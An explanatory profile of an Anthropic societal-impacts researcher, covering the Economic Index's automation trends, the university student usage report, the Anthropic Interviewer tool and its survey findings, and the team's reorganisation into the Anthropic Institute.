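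The share of directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% by August 2025, which suggested that people were quickly learning to hand over whole tasks. Three months later it had fallen to 32%. Appel and colleagues suggested that new features, such as memory and file creation, had encouraged people to work with Claude more closely, though they still thought the underlying trend was towards automation. They had also switched the model that assigned the labels from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. They described the effect of such changes as modest, but the movements they were trying to explain were only four or five percentage points.

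The next edition found evidence against another early idea, that experienced users would automate more. In February 2026, people who had joined at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to refine work with Claude and less likely to simply hand it over. These groups may have differed from the start, since people who had given up on Claude were no longer in the data.

Chat conversations also show less of the automation than they used to, because programming has been moving to Claude Code, a tool that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Computer and mathematical tasks still made up 35% of chat conversations in February 2026, but their share had been falling there and growing in API traffic. Even for the same kind of work, the amount of back-and-forth depends heavily on the product. When people produce a blog post or article, the median conversation has 13 rounds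 in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt.

Later editions have also addressed some of the first paper's weaknesses. Handa and colleagues counted every task in an occupation equally and ignored whether Claude did it well. Appel and colleagues weighted tasks by the time workers spend on them and by how often Claude succeeded. Data entry workers moved up sharply because, although only two of their nine tasks appeared in the data, one was reading and entering data, which takes up most of their day. Microbiologists moved down because Claude can't do their laboratory work. Claude judged whether it had succeeded, so these estimates could be too generous. Anthropic has also used the Index to build a measure of "observed exposure", which rates a job as more exposed to AI if people use Claude for its tasks at work and in automated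 ways.

The June 2026 edition, the latest, replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling. It also added a survey and linked about 9,700 people's answers to their use of Claude. Respondents who automated the most expected AI to take on more of their tasks, but they were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. The respondents were regular Claude users, and about 30% of them worked in computer and mathematical jobs, so their optimism may not extend to other workers.

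Handa's role in these later editions appears to be small. The September 2025, January 2026 and March 2026 editions list him in the acknowledgements, not as an author. Tamkin and McCain were still listed as authors in January, but in March they too appeared only in the acknowledgements. The lead authors are now researchers such as Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, and the Index belongs to Anthropic's Economics team.

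## What has he worked on since, and what is his role now?

After the first Economic Index paper, Handa used Clio to study university students, a group the Index had not covered separately. He then led a project that asked people about AI directly instead of analysing their conversations.

### How students use Claude

Anthropic published its Education Report on university students in April 2025. Handa lists himself and Drew Bent as its joint first authors, followed by Tamkin, McCain, Durmus and others.

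The researchers began with a million conversations from accounts with university email addresses. They narrowed these down to 574,740 academic conversations from an 18-day period, according to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*. An AI model judged whether each user was a student or staff, according to an economics blog's *Anthropic on how university students are using generative AI* (2025).

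This method misses students who use a personal email address, and it may include some teachers. In *Anthropic Education Report*, Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, thought that some of the student requests looked like teaching tasks, such as one about teaching the basics of programming. University staff do use Claude, and Anthropic analysed about 74,000 conversations from higher education professionals for a later report. It is not known how many staff were included in the student sample.

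Students of science and technology, especially computer science, were heavily overrepresented. They tended to ask Claude to write or analyse code, while social science students asked it to explain theories.

The report also divided conversations into four styles of working with Claude. In two of them, which Peters (2025) calls direct problem solving and direct output creation in *Empowering Educators*, students asked for an answer to a problem or a finished piece of work. In the other two, they worked towards these together with Claude. Each style made up between 23% and 29% of conversations, so students asked for a direct result about half the time.

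Some of this looked like cheating. Students asked for the answers to multiple-choice questions and had Claude reword text to get it past plagiarism checks. The rewording is hard to explain innocently. The multiple-choice questions are less clear, because they could come from a graded test or a practice sheet, and the conversation often doesn't show which.

The report also raised the worry that students were handing over their thinking to Claude. According to The Decoder, students mainly used Claude for "creating" (39.8%) and "analyzing" (30.2%), two of the higher levels in Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of thinking skills that teachers often use. These labels describe only Claude's part of the work. A request to analyze a poem gets the same label whether the student compares the analysis with her own or hands it in, so the figures don't measure how much thinking students gave up. Anthropic's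 researchers called for more work on how AI affects learning.

The report appeared just as Anthropic launched Claude for Education, a version for universities with special learning modes. Publishing evidence of cheating at that moment somewhat supports Ganguli's claim that his team can release awkward findings. But worries about cheating may also make universities more eager to buy a version designed for learning.

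### Anthropic Interviewer

McCain told Field that the team could see only conversations, so it had to "sort of guess" at AI's effect on society. Handa led an attempt to fill that gap with Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude set up to plan and conduct research interviews and help analyse them.

Among Handa's projects at Anthropic, Anthropic Interviewer is the most clearly his own. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) credits him with leading the project, designing and prototyping the tool, carrying out the surveys and interviews, analysing the data and writing the report. Michael Stern led the tool's integration into Claude's website, McCain co-led the technical infrastructure behind the prototypes, and Jane Leibrock contributed to all of the methodology.

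Interviewer works in three stages:

1. **Planning.** Researchers give Claude their research goal, their hypotheses about the people they will interview, and advice on good interviewing. Claude drafts the questions and the order of the conversation, and the researchers edit the draft.
2. **Interviewing.** Claude holds a written conversation of 10 to 15 minutes with each person. It follows the plan but adapts its questions to the answers.
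3. **Analysis.** Claude and a researcher go through the transcripts to answer the research questions and find illustrative quotations. A separate AI tool groups recurring themes and counts how many people raised each one.

The shared plan makes hundreds of interviews comparable, but it also means the researchers' hypotheses can influence the questions from the start. The theme counts need some caution too, because the report describes no check of them against human readers, whereas the Index paper did check its labels that way.

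Anthropic tested the tool on 1,250 people from crowdwork platforms, websites where people take on small tasks. All the participants had another main job. The general sample of 1,000 included people in education (17%), computing and mathematics (16%), and arts and media (14%). Anthropic also recruited 125 creative professionals, nearly half of them writers, and 125 scientists from more than 50 disciplines.

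In a survey that accompanied the interviews, 86% of the general sample said AI saved them time and 65% were satisfied with its role in their work. In the interviews, 69% mentioned a social stigma around using AI at work. One fact-checker told nobody how they worked and kept quiet when a colleague said they hated AI.

Anxiety about the future was also common, at 55%, while 41% felt secure and thought human skills were irreplaceable. Most of the anxious people had responded in some way. A quarter of them set limits on their use of AI, like the educator who always wrote lesson plans without it, and another quarter changed their role at work. An interpreter was preparing to leave the profession. Only 8% of the sample were anxious and had no clear plan.

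Among the creatives, 97% said AI saved them time and 68% said it improved their work. They also worried about money. A voice actor said that some kinds of voice work, such as industrial recordings, had "essentially died", and a creative director admitted to no longer hiring a product photographer who used to charge $2,000 a day. All 125 wanted to stay in control of their work, but many conceded that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas.

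The scientists worried less about their jobs, partly because they didn't think AI could do the core of their research. They mostly used it for reading the literature, coding and writing. Trust and reliability were the main obstacle in 79% of their interviews, and one mathematician said checking AI's output took as long as doing the work. Even so, 91% wanted more help from AI, and many hoped it would generate new scientific ideas. These answers date from 2025, and AI's scientific abilities have improved a great deal since.

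Nearly half of the participants gave their interview the highest satisfaction rating, and 99% would recommend the format. But the test had no human interviewers for comparison, so it can't show whether people are more or less open with Claude than with a person. Participants also knew that an AI was asking them about AI, which may have affected their answers. Most were Western, and people who take on online tasks may be more comfortable with AI than other workers.

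### Did people misjudge how they use AI?

In the interviews, 65% of people described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35% as automation. Anthropic compared these figures with the Index's from August 2025, which were 47% augmentation and 49% automation.

Anthropic suggests several explanations. The interviewees may differ from Claude's users. They were also talking about their jobs, whereas many conversations with Claude aren't about work. They may also use several companies' AI tools for different purposes, and the Index covers only one company's tools.

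People may also rework Claude's answers after closing the chat, as the Index paper noted. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, researchers in the 2026 Stanford study found that people usually adapted what Claude produced instead of using it word for word. This supports the Index paper's point, but it is only indirect evidence of what people did after the chat, because it relies on Claude's reading of the conversations.

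The remaining plausible explanations are that people describe their use inaccurately, or see it as more collaborative than it is. With so much stigma around AI, "I work with it" is a more comfortable answer than "it does the work for me", and the creatives' admissions show that people can value control without always having it.

Anthropic's list leaves out a simpler reason. The 65% is a share of people, grouped by their main way of using AI, while the 47% is a share of conversations. Suppose 100 people each have the same number of conversations. If 65 of them collaborate with AI in 60% of their conversations, and the other 35 do so in 23% of theirs, then 47% of all the conversations are collaborative, even though everyone could have described their main use correctly.

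The comparison also depends on the date chosen, since the Index's figure for augmentation was back up to 52% by November 2025. It is too imprecise to show that people misjudged their own use, although Anthropic calls the difference a "gap between perception and practice".

A better test would compare each person's answers with their own conversations. Anthropic may now do something close to this for interviews completed after 23 March 2026, by combining people's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. It has also published the transcripts of the original 1,250 interviews, with the participants' consent, so other researchers can check how it classified the answers.

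### Later interview studies

Anthropic next offered the interview to Claude users generally. Over one week in December 2025, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published on 18 March 2026, credits Huang with leading the project, designing and running the analysis, and writing the report. Handa and McCain "helped with analysis".

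Of the participants, 67% viewed AI positively, and 81% said it had already taken a step towards what they wanted from it. Their most common worry was unreliability, at 27%. Many began by talking about productivity, but when Claude asked what they hoped it would make possible, they talked about having more time for family or leisure. Usage records could not have shown that, although asking about deeper hopes also makes that kind of answer more likely. All the participants were active Claude users, and Claude asked about their hopes before their concerns, so the results probably overstate how positive people in general are about AI.

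Handa had a smaller part in a study of Anthropic's staff, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), which Huang also led. He was fourth of seven authors, and Anthropic credits him with "infrastructure for the interviewing process". In August 2025, the researchers surveyed 132 employees and interviewed 53. Staff described using Claude to learn unfamiliar code and to take on work outside their expertise. The share of Claude Code use that went into building new features had risen from 14% to 37%, though staff did not necessarily build more features overall. The survey was not anonymous, and employees may hesitate to tell their own company that its product doesn't help them.

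### His role now

In October 2025, Handa's web page listed him as a research scientist and member of the technical staff. In December 2025, Field described him as working on AI's economic impact and on how students use Claude. His latest dated credit appears to be for the 80,508 interviews, in March 2026. It shows he was still contributing to the team's research then, but doesn't give his title.

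That same month, Anthropic moved his team, Societal Impacts, into the new Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, who also became the company's Head of Public Benefit. The Institute also took in two other existing groups, Economic Research and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what AI systems can do. Anthropic says the Institute is meant to tell the public what the company is learning about the effects of powerful AI and to work with outsiders on the risks. Its first recruits included the economist Anton Korinek and Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI.

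The new structure put the Economic Index and Handa's team under the same leadership. The Institute plans to release more detailed Index data more often, which Anthropic hopes will give early warning of disruption to jobs.

By November 2026, the Societal Impacts team described its task as measuring Claude's effect on "how people think, work, and relate to one another", and using the results to improve Anthropic's models and products. Anthropic says it does this partly through new tests and changes to Claude's behaviour. That matches what most of the team had asked for a year earlier, but Anthropic's account doesn't show how often it changes Claude because of the team's findings.

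The team also supports outside researchers. In spring 2026, Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, use Clio, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights, to study Claude conversations in studies they designed themselves. The researchers saw only grouped results. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and anything that might help people misuse Claude, but otherwise had no say over the findings. This eases the problem of only Anthropic's staff being able to study such data, though Anthropic still chooses who gets access.

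The team's most recent study, Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use*, came out on 2 December 2026. It found that the wellbeing of about 2,000 Claude users tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. The report on the 80,508 interviews had announced a wellbeing study as the next use of Interviewer.

### His own views

Handa has left little public record of what he thinks about AI's effects. Field quotes every team member she names except him. On his web page, he doesn't say which effects worry him most or what companies and governments should do, and the exercises on regulation that he ran at Brown covered both sides.

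The Interviewer report, which Handa wrote, is the closest thing to a statement from him. It argues that a company has to ask people about AI directly if it wants to "center humans in the development of models", and calls people's relationship with AI "one of the great sociological questions of our time". Handa may well believe both, but the report is written on Anthropic's behalf throughout, Stuart Ritchie helped with its framing and writing, and all thirteen authors gave feedback on the project.
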